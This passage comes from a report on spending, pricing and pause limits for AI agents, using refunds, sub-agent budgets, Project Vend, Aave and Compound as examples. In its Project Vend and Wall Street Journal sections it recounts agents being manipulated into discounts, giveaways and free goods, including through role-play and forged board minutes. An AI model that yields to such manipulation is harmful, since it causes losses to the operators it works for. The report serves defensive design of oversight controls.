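2. It sends the request and the number to the payment company.
3. The payment company pays $20 and records the number with the result, but its reply gets lost.
4. The gateway sends the same request with the same number.
5. The payment company finds the number in its records and returns the earlier result without paying again.

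The payment company has to support this and keep the numbers for longer than the gateway keeps retrying. If it deletes them after a day, it will treat a retry on the second day as a new refund.

The model shouldn't choose the number that identifies a refund request. An agent that gets an error may call the tool again, and if it also makes up a new number, the payment company will treat the call as a separate refund. The gateway can prevent this by tying the number to the buyer's complaint. It then treats a second call for the same complaint and amount as a retry, but gives a second complaint about the same order its own number.

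The marketplace's other limits block only some duplicates. Rule 2 blocks a second full refund on a $60 lamp but allows a second $20 refund for a scratched lampshade, because the $40 total is below the price paid.

A retry of a $20 refund should use the existing reservation, because the gateway has already counted that refund. If the gateway reserved a new $20 for each attempt, five attempts at one refund would take $100 out of the day's limit.

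### A signed ceiling is not a running balance

Some systems write the spending limit into the agent's credential. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which a signed token names the agent and the tools it may use, and sets an expiry time and a budget. When an agent passes work to another, it adds a signed section to the token that can narrow these terms but not widen them. In one example, an orchestrating agent with a budget of $5.00 passes $0.50 to a research agent, which passes $0.10 to a helper.

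The budget in each token is a ceiling for that token. A service that receives a helper's token checks the signatures, the expiry time, the permitted tools and that the budget isn't negative, but it doesn't add up what the helper has spent. If each search costs $0.03, the helper could run 100 searches for $3.00, and the token would look just as valid on the last search. A paper voucher marked "up to $10" has the same weakness if shops don't collect it or report its use to each other.

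Prakash relies on the software that runs the agents to track total spending. A token can carry a record of the actual cost, but the agent that did the work writes it afterwards, and by default nobody else verifies it. A thief can also reuse a stolen token until it expires, so the service needs another safeguard, such as a number that it accepts only once.

In tests, the protocol rejected all 600 attacks, including forged tokens and attempts to use tools outside the permitted set. None of the six kinds of attack tried to overspend by using a valid token repeatedly, so the tests don't show whether the protocol limits total spending.

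A signed spending limit lets a service refuse an oversized request without contacting a central server, and it shows who authorised the agent. But the operator also needs a single record of spending that every payment updates before it goes through. If several services accept the same token, each must either check that record or receive a fixed share of the budget in advance.

### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

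Suppose the marketplace gives a purchasing agent $900 for packaging, and the agent starts three sub-agents to buy boxes, tape and labels. If the only rule is that no sub-agent's ceiling may exceed its parent's, each can have a ceiling of $900 and together they can spend $2,700. The total is safe if the software enforces

> c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

where each c is what one agent spends and B is the original budget.

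In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) sets each sub-agent's budget ceiling no higher than its parent's. The sub-agent also inherits the amount its parent has already used, so if the purchasing agent has spent $600, its sub-agent starts with at most $300 left. The software updates the amount used before each action. Muruaga proves that the possible damage can't grow as one agent delegates to the next. However, two sub-agents of the same parent could each inherit and spend the same $300 unless their purchases count towards a shared total.

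The parent can instead split the money. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) suggest holding back 10–15% for unexpected costs and dividing the rest equally or by the expected difficulty of each task. With 10% held back, the purchasing agent has $810 to share, or $270 for each sub-agent. If boxes cost $350, the first sub-agent can't buy them even if the others have money to spare. Ye and Tan therefore return unspent money to a common pool when a sub-agent finishes.

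AESP reserves a sub-agent's limits from its parent's remaining budget and also charges each purchase to the parent. The purchasing agent and its sub-agents therefore can't spend more in total than the original limit, however many sub-agents it starts.

Software can divide a budget incorrectly even though the task takes only subtraction. Sikaroudi (2026) describes two faults in version 0.0.3 of *Concordat*, a Python library of about 850 lines. Concordat subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's budget, so a parent with $100 that gives away $30 should have $70 left. One fault was that version 0.0.3 accepted negative allowances, which let a parent increase its own budget. A parent with $100 that gave away −$50 would have $100 − (−$50) = $150.

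The second fault was that the software running the agents did not stop them when their dollar budget ran out. An operator could set a limit of $10 and see it in the settings, but the agent would continue after spending the $10. Version 0.0.4 fixed both faults by requiring amounts to be finite and non-negative and by stopping a run when any limited amount reaches zero.

Concordat counts tool calls and tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Even the corrected version doesn't include model prices, so the operator's application has to report each charge in dollars. If a programmer forgets to send the charges, the remaining budget never falls.

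Sikaroudi's published experiment tested a different feature, which withholds tools until the customer agrees to a change. Simulated airline customers told the agent to hurry up and stop asking. With GPT-4.1, an ordinary agent changed bookings without a clear "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks, while the Concordat agent never did. This is good evidence for withholding tools, but little evidence about the budget code.

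An operator can catch faults like Concordat's by testing the spending limit directly with a payment that exactly reaches it, one that exceeds it by a cent, a negative amount and two simultaneous requests. Testing only ordinary purchases well within the budget would have missed both of Concordat's faults.

### The cost of running the model

An agent can also spend money without calling a payment tool. Model providers usually charge for each token, so an agent stuck in a loop keeps incurring charges. Ye and Tan cite a report of two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The account is second-hand, but it shows why a limit on refunds doesn't cap everything an agent can spend.

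The amount of a refund is known before it is issued, but the length of a model's answer isn't known until the model finishes. Ye and Tan's software checks the total after each call and can refuse the next one, but it can't undo a call that has exceeded the budget. In one trial, the software halted an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens after it had used 56,000.

They nevertheless report no violations of the shared budget in 50 trials with teams of three agents. This is consistent with the overshoot because the rule they tested only limits the total budget handed out to agents. The result doesn't show that every agent stayed within its share.

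The operator can limit the overshoot by reserving the most that the next call could cost:

> largest cost = input tokens × input price + maximum output tokens × output price

The software can estimate the number of input tokens before a call, and many providers let it cap the number of output tokens. Suppose a model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A call with 100,000 input tokens and at most 8,000 output tokens can cost up to $0.42. If only $0.40 remains, the software can refuse the call or reduce the cap to 6,000 tokens, which lowers the maximum to $0.39. A low cap may cut off an answer, so the operator pays for something it can't use.

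Ye and Tan also ran programming agents with and without limits on 70 problems. The limited agents used an average of 3,461 tokens, compared with 34,606 for the others, and solved slightly fewer problems, a difference that could be due to chance. The limited agents also had at most three rounds of revision instead of six and saw regular reminders of how much they had used. These differences probably explain much of the saving, because the token budget was 50,000, far above the limited agents' average use.

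Costs can also rise because each new call usually includes the earlier conversation. *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, warns that the customer pays for this accumulated text on every call. If each call adds 2,000 tokens, the 50th call has 100,000 input tokens, and all 50 calls together have 2.55 million. Providers may discount repeated text, but limiting the number of calls is still a poor substitute for limiting cost.

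### Stating a maximum before the run

An operator may want to know the worst possible bill before starting an agent. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, calculate the maximum number of attempts from a settings file. Their system divides a job into steps. An agent attempts a step, and a separate check that the agent can't edit decides whether it succeeded. A failed step can send work back to an earlier one, which they call a repair. The maximum is

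> attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

where each m is the number of attempts allowed at one step in a round and R is the number of repairs allowed in the whole job. If three steps allow 3, 3 and 4 attempts and the job allows two repairs, the agents can make at most 3 × 10 = 30 attempts. The repair limit has to cover the whole job. With separate limits for each step, two steps could keep restarting each other for ever.

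The formula counts attempts, so calculating a maximum cost in dollars requires a limit on the cost of each attempt. If no attempt can cost more than $0.50, the job in the example can cost at most $15. Bhardwaj and colleagues also let the operator set a token budget, but their proofs concern attempts and elapsed time.

Another limit halts an agent that has stopped making progress. In one set of tests, the system allowed ten attempts but halted the agent after three in a row that changed nothing, so an agent that never changed anything used three attempts instead of ten. The results matched the predictions in all four cases, but the agent was a simple program designed to stall on schedule. A real agent might keep making useless edits, which the system would count as changes.

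The project also found that one of its own limits did not work. A job with a 120-second limit ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds because the software checked the elapsed time only between attempts. An unrelated default setting stopped the job. The limit had passed validation and appeared in the settings and on the screen before the run, so an operator had good reason to trust it.

When Bhardwaj and colleagues fixed this, they found that most of the declared times were far too short. Of 69 ready-made jobs, 65 allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, or six seconds each. They measured a median of 48.3 seconds for one turn by a real agent. The jobs had worked only because nobody had enforced the limit on a real agent. The project now allows 90 seconds per attempt, plus time for the agent to write a note about unfinished work. The declared maximum includes this extra time, so writing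 the note can't push the agent past it.

The separate check still has its own time allowance. In the released software, this allowance equals the limit for the whole job, so a job with a 900-second limit could last up to 1,800 seconds.

### What vendors say their products do

Vendors' documents describe what a product is meant to do and rarely include independent tests. AWS recommends separate budgets for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day, with a check before every call. AWS says customers can enforce these budgets at the gateway of its AgentCore service, outside the agent, so that a manipulated prompt can't bypass them. It also recommends slowing an agent down as it nears a daily budget and reserving sudden cutoffs for runaway sessions. The guidance gives no figures on how well this works. It concerns the cost of running agents, so a customer whose agent issues refunds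 still needs a separate limit on the refunds.

Fireblocks documents limits on the payments themselves, covering most of the five kinds. An operator should still test what happens when several payments arrive together, because a documented daily limit may not include a reservation.

Card networks and payment protocols also address how to prove that a customer authorised a purchase. Prakash lists Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a proposal for a cryptographic record of transactions that agents start. Such a record can help settle a dispute, but it doesn't by itself cap total spending. Before relying on any payment protocol for agents, including AP2, an operator should find out which system keeps the running total and whether that system can refuse a payment.

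Each product's limit also applies only to the money that passes through that product. If the marketplace's agent can pay refunds through a card processor and a cryptocurrency wallet, and each has a limit of $2,000 a day, the agent can pay out $4,000 a day. To keep the total at $2,000, the operator can split that amount between the two services or route every payment through a gateway that reserves money from one shared total. With a split, each service's limit holds even if the gateway fails, but a buyer may have to wait for a refund because one service has reached its limit while the other still has money left.

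## How price limits work

Spending limits count money going out, so they don't register goods sold too cheaply. Suppose an item costs a shop $40 and its agent sets the price at $5 instead of $50. If 1,000 customers buy it before anyone notices, the shop loses $35,000 while its spending counter reads zero. The bank balance even rises by $5,000, so an employee who watches only the balance might think sales were going well. The loss is

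> loss = (cost − price) × units sold

To contain it, an operator has to limit the gap between cost and price, the number of units sold, or both.

### Floors, ceilings, steps, waits and unit caps

A floor is the lowest price the agent may set, and a ceiling is the highest. A step limit restricts how far one change can move the price, usually as a percentage of the current price, and a waiting time sets the shortest interval between changes. A unit cap limits how many items the shop can sell at a new price before a person confirms the price.

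A 10% step limit would block a cut from $50 to $5, but it doesn't block a series of smaller cuts:

> price after n cuts of 10% = $50 × 0.9ⁿ

The first three cuts lower the price to $45, $40.50 and $36.45, so the third takes it below cost. After 22 cuts it is $4.92. Without a waiting time, an agent could make all 22 cuts in a minute. With a 24-hour wait between cuts, the price falls below cost two days after the first cut and below $5 after three weeks. The wait gives an employee time to notice, but only a price floor limits how far the price can fall.

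Step limits also slow down corrections. If the agent wrongly cuts the price from $50 to $45, a 10% step limit lets it raise the price only to $49.50, and a waiting time may delay that increase. The software should therefore let the agent restore the last price that a person confirmed, regardless of the step limit and waiting time.

A unit cap is useful because the floor may be wrong. If somebody recorded the item's cost as $4 instead of $40, a price of $5 passes the floor. A cap of 20 units limits the loss to $700, whereas selling 1,000 units would lose $35,000. But a fault such as confusing two currencies can misprice 1,000 listings at once, and a cap on each listing would still allow a loss of $700,000, so the shop also needs a cap on total sales at unconfirmed prices. These caps may end a successful sale early if nobody is available to confirm the price.

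The marketplace's Rule 3 already has a floor and a ceiling. A fuller version could read:

```
RULE 3   set_price(listing, price)
  allow if   price is within the existing floor and ceiling
        and  price is within 5% of the current price
        and  the last change was at least 24 hours ago
  after 20 sales at an unconfirmed price
             restore the last confirmed price
  exempt from the step limit and the wait
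             restoring the last confirmed price
```

When a proposed price breaks a limit, the software can refuse it or move it to the nearest allowed price. Suppose an item sells for $50, its price floor is $40, and the agent enters $4.95 instead of $49.50. Refusal leaves the price at $50, while adjustment lowers it to $40, which nobody intended. Refusal is safer against typing errors, but a shop that changes thousands of prices a day may prefer adjustment because it still lets prices update.

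A price can also be within the limits and still be bad. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) simulated pricing agents whose output had to obey a cost floor, a 15% step limit and a fixed price range. The limits held, but they only partly reduced the harm from misleading market information.

A pricing agent can still be useful when its price changes are limited. *AIGP* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that sets discounts on Tao Factory, an Alibaba shopping service. The model chooses how much to change a product's discount each day, and the system accepts only changes that the business rules allow. In a 14-day trial, the value of goods sold was 13.21% higher than with the company's existing pricing system. The trial compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how the limits themselves affected the result.

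### Discounts, refunds, credits and free goods

An agent can lower what a customer pays without changing a price. If the agent gives a buyer a 10% discount code for the $60 lamp, the buyer pays $54, which is below its $57 cost, but the agent never called the pricing tool, so Rule 3 never checked the sale. The shop's real income from an item is

> amount kept = price charged − discounts − refunds − credits

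The operator can apply the floor to the checkout price after all discounts, so that it also holds when customers combine several codes. It can't apply the floor to every refund, because a buyer whose lamp arrived broken should get the full $60 back. The marketplace already caps total refunds, but other concessions, such as discounts and credits, should count towards the same limit, because an agent that has used up its discounts may offer the same customers refunds or credits instead.

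> discounts + refunds + credits + normal price of goods given away ≤ daily budget

The software should charge a store credit to this budget when the agent issues it. If it waited until the customer spent the credit, an agent could promise $10,000 today and the counter wouldn't move until next month. A popular promotion can use up a shared budget, leaving no money for refunds on broken goods. The operator can prevent this by reserving part of the budget for refunds.

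### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, talked to customers on Slack and could change prices at the self-checkout. Its instructions were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

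Claudius lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without researching them, sometimes below cost. The shop's steepest loss came from buying many cubes and pricing them below what it had paid. Customers persuaded Claudius to issue discount codes, which others used to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who were nearly all its customers, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

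A price floor at the checkout would not have been enough, because Claudius also quoted prices in conversation. If it quoted a price below the floor, the shop would have had to honour the quote or break a promise to the customer. The operator can avoid this by having the agent get each quote from a tool that applies the same limits as the checkout.

Claudius also missed chances to charge more. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a soft drink available online for $15, and Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand just once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. A 10% limit on each price change would have blocked this 18% increase, which was one of its few good pricing decisions.

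Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports better results, with weeks of negative profit margin largely disappearing as the phase went on. Anthropic had moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and given it a record of what it had paid for each item. Claudius could also compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions now required it to research the price and delivery time before answering a customer's request for a new product.

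Anthropic counts these procedures among its most effective changes and says the research tools helped a lot. It also credits better prompts with reducing unwise discounts, and notes that employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Because the model, tools, instructions and customers' behaviour all changed, we can't tell from the results how much each contributed.

Another addition was a supervising agent called Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. In one message it told Claudius that every financial decision needed its approval and that no price could have a margin below 50%. On a $40 item, that would mean charging at least $80. Anthropic reports these changes after Seymour's arrival:

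| Concession | Change |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

Judged by discounts alone, this would have looked like a success. Anthropic gives no starting numbers or dollar amounts, so it is unclear whether the total value of the concessions rose or fell. Seymour refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suggests the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive.

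A supervising model's decisions depend on its judgement, so it is not a hard limit. The operator can have software refuse any discount that the supervisor hasn't approved, but this guarantees only that the supervisor considers each one. If two models each approve 10% of bad discounts, 1% get past both when their mistakes are independent, and 10% when they always make the same mistakes. Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. For example, neither objected when an engineer proposed a contract fixing the price of onions to be bought in January, and another employee had to tell them that US law bans this kind of contract.

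### The newsroom test

The Wall Street Journal's newsroom tested both setups for three weeks in late 2025. According to Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, nearly 70 journalists could bargain with the first version of Claudius. One sent more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a one-day free-for-all. Another then cited an invented company rule to make it stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It had also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

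The second version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour Cash in charge, refused price cuts for a while. Then the first reporter produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that never took place. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. Seymour discussed this with Claudius and accepted it, and everything was free again.

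Anthropic and Andon Labs thought the long build-up of messages might have made Claudius lose track of its goals and rules. Anthropic's Logan Graham added that the model had fewer guardrails than the ones customers use. Both explanations are plausible, but in either case a price floor in the checkout software would have rejected a price of zero, because the check would not have depended on the minutes. The floor would not have prevented theft from a cabinet that had no locks, or the PlayStation purchase, since stopping that would have taken a spending limit.

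### Bounded changes at Aave

Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service that runs on smart contracts, limits how far and how often its managers can change its settings. The holders of its token normally vote on changes, but so-called risk stewards may make small ones without a vote. LlamaRisk's *Risk Stewards Cooldown Reduction & Umbrella Pauser Role Reassignment* (2026) lists the bounds, which include these:

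| Setting | Largest single change | Minimum wait |
|---|---|---|
| Total that users may borrow of one asset | 100% of the current cap | 72 hours |
| Extra interest when an asset is in heavy demand | 20 percentage points | 72 hours |
| Share of their collateral's value that users may borrow | 0.5 percentage points | 72 hours |
| Price cap on a stablecoin, a token meant to hold a steady value | 0.5% | 72 hours |

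The smallest steps apply to settings that affect existing loans. If Aave values a borrower's collateral too low, other users can buy it at a discount, a process called liquidation.

Software can also make some of these changes automatically. Automated changes to borrowing and deposit caps are limited to 30% up or down every three days, according to Goverland, a site that records Aave's votes. In the system described in Aave DAO's *Chaos Risk Agents* (2025), one smart contract verifies the waiting time, another can verify that the new value is in range, and each automated agent holds only the permissions for its own task. By May 2025, software from the risk manager Chaos Labs had made 140 changes on three blockchains. Chaos Labs' *Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification* (2025) proposed leaving newly listed assets and small markets to people, partly because small markets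 may need larger changes than the software could make.

These bounds compound like the 10% price cuts. Ten increases of 30% in a month would make a cap nearly 14 times as large. In 2026, LlamaRisk proposed halving the wait for some settings to 36 hours because the longer wait was blocking legitimate growth. Under that proposal, a cap that could double once in three days could double twice, to four times its original size. One supporter wrote that the proposal wouldn't expand the risk boundaries, since the largest single change stayed the same. But total growth also depends on how often changes are allowed, so an operator has to choose the maximum change and the wait together.

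The maximum size of each change can also be too small. Aave planned to automate an interest rate, with changes of at most four percentage points every eight hours. In a comment on *Chaos Labs Risk Stewards*, LlamaRisk warned that it was uncertain how borrowers would react under market stress and recommended more flexibility.

A step limit caused an accident on 10 March 2026 involving wstETH, a token whose exchange rate rises slowly as it earns rewards. Aave caps the rate it will accept so that nobody can inflate the token's value and borrow too much against it. The cap depends on a stored past exchange rate, its date and an allowance for growth since then. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains that the company's software tried to raise the stored rate from 1.1572 to 1.2282, but a limit of 3% every three days allowed only 1.1919. The date had no such limit, so the software updated it in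 full.

The resulting cap was about 2.85% below the true exchange rate, so Aave undervalued the collateral. This let liquidators buy about $26 million of it from 34 accounts. They gained about 499 ether, some of which Aave later recovered for the borrowers.

A shop could make the same mistake with a price and a pack size. Suppose an agent replaces a $20 lamp with a pack of three for $54. A 10% step limit caps the new price at $22, but the three-pack description still goes live, so the shop sells three lamps for $22. The software should accept or refuse the two changes together.

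LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) notes that this was the automated agent's first update and that a simulation would have caught the error. It recommends asking, before approving an agent, what would happen if the agent made the most extreme change its limits allow. Chaos Labs replied that the stored rate had gone more than a year without an update, which created an unusually large gap. It promised to add a check that rejects any cap below the current rate plus room for expected growth.

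LlamaRisk also reported that an automated interest rate stayed below its published floor for more than 125 hours in February 2026, so the floor was evidently not a hard limit.

Chaos Labs has since left Aave. Its transition plan switched off most automated changes and had people make them through the same bounded system instead. Some automation has returned. LlamaRisk's *Monthly Community Update* (2026) describes a new automated system for one type of collateral.

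### Where the cost and reference price come from

Like other hard limits, a price floor has to be based on records that the agent can't edit. If an agent restocks a shop and records its own purchases, mistakenly entering too low a cost will lower the floor. The operator should instead take costs from suppliers' invoices or payment records, and include delivery and card fees so that a sale at the floor doesn't lose money.

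The reference price can drift even if nobody edits it. If it is yesterday's price, a 10% band around it only limits each day's change to 10%. An average over the previous 30 days moves more slowly, but an agent that always charges 10% less than the average will bring a $50 item below $40 on the 25th day. A price that an employee has confirmed doesn't drift, though it can go out of date. Competitors' prices stay current, but a competitor's low price may be a mistake or a discount on damaged stock.

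Taking the cost and the reference price from different sources limits the damage when one is wrong. If a seller types the lamp's cost as $5.70 instead of $57, the floor based on cost becomes useless. The floor based on the $60 reference price still keeps the agent from charging less than $54, so the seller can lose at most $3 a lamp.

### When the market price really has fallen

A floor can also cause losses when the fall in price is real. When the cryptocurrency LUNA collapsed in May 2022, the lending service Venus Protocol was using a price feed from the company Chainlink that stopped at a floor of $0.107 while the market price kept falling. According to The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022), the market price reached $0.01. Two accounts deposited 230 million LUNA, worth about $2.3 million at that price. Venus valued the deposits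 at over $24 million and let the accounts borrow about $13.5 million.

That floor applied to a measurement of the market, whereas a shop's floor applies to what it charges. If an agent also buys goods and its software replaces every market price below $107 with $107, the agent may pay $107 for a used phone worth $10. The software should report the true price, or that it has no reliable one, and apply limits only to the agent's actions.

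Price floors do harm when stock loses its value. Suppose a grocer paid $3 a box for strawberries that will spoil overnight, and customers will pay only $1. With a floor at cost, the grocer sells none and loses $3 a box, but selling at $1 would reduce the loss to $2. The agent shouldn't be able to remove the floor itself, because someone could then get cheap strawberries by falsely reporting that the fruit had spoiled. It can ask an employee to approve a lower floor for a set number of boxes until closing time. If the employee allows 200 boxes at $1 and the report is false, the grocer loses at most $400.

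## When an agent may pause a live process

Limits on refunds and prices restrict an agent's own actions, but an agent may also notice a problem with payments that other software is about to make. Suppose fraudsters open seller accounts at the marketplace and use stolen cards to buy from themselves. The marketplace's software will send them $150,000 at five o'clock. At ten to five a fraud alarm goes off, and the agent sees it before any employee does. A pause right is permission to suspend a process temporarily without cancelling or reversing it. With this right, the agent can hold that batch of payments until someone can look at it.

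### Pausing, cancelling and reversing

Several other powers resemble a pause, but they do more damage when the suspicion is wrong.

| Power | What happens at the marketplace | If the sellers were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Pause settlement | Payments wait, and the marketplace still owes them | Sellers get their money late |
| Cancel a payment | The payment never goes out | The marketplace has to set up a new one |
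| Reverse a payment | Money comes back from a seller who already had it | The seller may have spent it, and has to be repaid |
| Refuse new business | Buyers can't order, but earlier payments still go out | Sellers lose sales |
| Shut down | Orders, payments, refunds and support all stop | Everyone is affected, including buyers waiting for refunds |

The agent's pause tool should only hold payouts, not refuse new orders. Refusing new orders wouldn't have kept the $150,000 from being paid out, because the fraudulent orders already existed. But if orders continue during a pause, honest sellers keep shipping goods without being paid. They can probably tolerate that for an hour, but not for a week.

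### Settlement finality

A pause can only stop payments that the marketplace can still withhold. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) cover institutions that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. They define final settlement as the irrevocable and unconditional transfer of an asset, or the discharge of an obligation. They also require a clear point after which nobody can withdraw an unsettled payment, so it can be too late to withdraw a payment even before it settles.

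Suppose the marketplace sends its batch to the bank at 5:00, the bank accepts withdrawals until 5:15, and settlement is final at 6:00. At 4:50 the agent can hold the whole batch. At 5:10 pausing the marketplace's software no longer stops the batch, and somebody has to ask the bank to withdraw it. At 5:30 it is too late to withdraw the batch, although no seller has been paid. After 6:00 the marketplace would have to get the money back from the fraudsters. The alarm therefore has to run before the batch leaves, and the gateway should check each payment's status in the bank's records.

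These cut-offs protect the people waiting for the money. The Reserve Bank of Australia warns that delaying settlement until the next business day can leave participants short of cash and exposed to each other's defaults. A seller who is owed $5,000 and must pay a supplier $4,000 that evening has the same problem on a smaller scale.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a batch is fraudulent, L the loss that a pause would avert and C the cost of the pause. Pausing pays if

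> p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

If a one-hour pause costs the marketplace and its sellers $3,000 and would prevent a $150,000 loss from fraud, the pause is worthwhile whenever the probability of fraud is above 2%.

An alarm doesn't have to be right very often to reach 2%. Suppose one batch in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the alarm goes off for 90% of fraudulent batches and 1% of honest ones. In 100,000 batches, the result would be:

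| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

After an alarm, the probability of fraud is 90 / 1,089, or about 8.3%, so about eleven alarms in twelve are false. Pausing is still right, because each pause costs $3,000 and averts an average loss of about $12,400. Over 100,000 batches, the pauses cost $3.3 million and avert $13.5 million in losses. An employee who counts only the false alarms might switch the system off.

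Whether a pause is worthwhile depends heavily on the inputs, though. If only one batch in 10,000 is fraudulent, the probability of fraud after an alarm is 0.9%, and pausing loses money. Pausing also loses money if the alarm misfires on 5% of honest batches, which lowers the probability to 1.8%. A supplier's claim that its alarm catches 90% of fraud is therefore not enough to justify a pause. If $120,000 of the $150,000 has already gone, a pause can save only $30,000 and needs a 10% probability of fraud to be worthwhile.

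Longer pauses need stronger evidence. If every hour costs $3,000:

| Length of pause | Cost | Probability needed | Worth it after an alarm (8.3%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $3,000 | 2% | Yes |
| 2 hours | $6,000 | 4% | Yes |
| 4 hours | $12,000 | 8% | Barely |
| 5 hours | $15,000 | 10% | No |
| 24 hours | $72,000 | 48% | No |

Later hours of a pause probably cost more than early ones, because a seller who can wait an hour may miss a wage payment after a day. If the first hour costs $3,000 and each further hour costs $1,000 more than the last, three hours cost $12,000 and four cost $18,000, so the limit falls to three hours.

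The table also assumes that an employee always finds the fraud before the pause ends. Suppose the chance of finding it is 50% within one hour, 80% within two and 90% within three. If the pause costs $3,000 an hour, the average gain is then about $3,200 for a one-hour pause, $3,900 for two hours and $2,200 for three. Two hours would be best, and speeding up the review would add more than lengthening the pause.

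### Pausing without the power to resume

Many designers let one party pause a process but require a different party to resume it. The argument for letting an agent pause but not resume is that a needless pause costs $3,000 an hour, whereas resuming too early can lose $150,000 within minutes, and nobody can undo that loss after settlement. An agent that can't resume payments is also less useful to an attacker who tricks it through prompt injection.

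Compound, a cryptocurrency lending service, adopted this split in 2019. According to OpenZeppelin (2019), a security company that audited the change, a new rule required every administrative change to be public for at least two days before taking effect. The delay let users withdraw their money before a change they disliked, but it also kept honest administrators from reacting quickly to a bug. Compound therefore created a pause guardian, which could act at once. The guardian could at first both pause and resume, but during the audit the developers removed its power to resume and left that to the administrator, who is subject to the delay.

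Compound's guardian could stop new deposits, new loans, transfers and the seizure of borrowers' collateral. It couldn't stop users from withdrawing deposits or repaying loans, except in one unusual case that Compound didn't intend. Much of what Compound called a pause was therefore a power to refuse new business.

OpenZeppelin also considered how a dishonest guardian could profit by placing a risky bet with borrowed money, keeping the winnings if it succeeded, and pausing the seizure of its own collateral if it failed. The auditors found that a guardian could interfere with its own replacement, and Compound fixed this by letting only the administrator appoint a guardian. An operator should likewise ask who gains from a delay before letting an agent cause it, and should prevent the agent from changing who holds the pause right.

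Other services have copied the split between pausing and resuming. Gauntlet's *Guide to protocol risk controls* notes that guardians in services built on Compound's governance software can't restore what they pause. Base's *Pause activity* describes separate roles for pausing and resuming a token, so that more people can hold the power to stop it. Gearbox Protocol's *Pausable/Unpausable admin* likewise treats pausing as the less sensitive role. These documents show that the design is popular, but they don't measure how well it works. According to Gauntlet, the guardian is usually a group of people who must sign jointly, not an AI agent.

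The marketplace should avoid the delay in resuming that Compound's version has. If resuming takes two days, a mistaken pause would cost $144,000 at $3,000 an hour, nearly as much as the fraud, so the person who can resume payments has to be easy to reach.

### Compound's 2021 error

A pause right helps only if it covers the process that goes wrong. Compound rewards its users with a token called COMP. On 29 September 2021, an upgrade introduced a fault that let some users claim far more COMP than intended, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). Compound's guardian could stop deposits and loans, but not rewards. Robert Leshner, founder of the company behind Compound, says in The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* that no administrator or community tool could switch the rewards off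 and that any change would take seven days. The delay was meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through, according to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, but it also delayed the repair.

Leshner first estimated that users could take at most 280,000 COMP, worth about $80 million, because the faulty contract held a limited amount. Somebody then moved more tokens into the contract, and ForkLog reports that Leshner raised his estimate to 490,000 COMP.

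Within hours of the discovery, a community member proposed temporarily switching off rewards. Token holders backed the proposal by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but the proposer withdrew it after the vote. The change would have made every attempt to claim COMP fail, breaking other companies' software. The repair that went ahead, which Compound Digest dates to 8 October and Blockworks to 9 October, avoided this problem.

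By mid-October, users had returned 163,000 of the wrongly claimed COMP, and about 200,000, worth roughly $60 million, were still missing. The total claimed was therefore about 363,000, compared with about 168,000 in The Block's early report. More than half the tokens seem to have left the protocol after the fault was public, when a quick pause could still have stopped them. But the withdrawn proposal shows that the pause would have needed careful design. At the marketplace, a held payment should appear as "delayed" in sellers' accounting software, because an error message might cause the software to fail or request the payment again.

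The guardian in Compound's current version can also pause withdrawals, according to Compound's documentation. Compound paused withdrawals in November 2025, when a token it accepted as collateral was trading at $0.86 but its price feed still showed $1.06. The Defiant's *Compound Resumes Withdrawals from USDC, USDS Markets After Gauntlet Proposal* explains that borrowers could have taken out more than the collateral was worth. The pause covered three markets while token holders voted on a longer-term change, and two reopened the next day, The Defiant reports. This is a good use of a pause, since the evidence was specific and a slower decision was already under way. However, it temporarily prevented depositors from withdrawing, which they could still do during a pause under the 2019 design.

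### How a pause does harm

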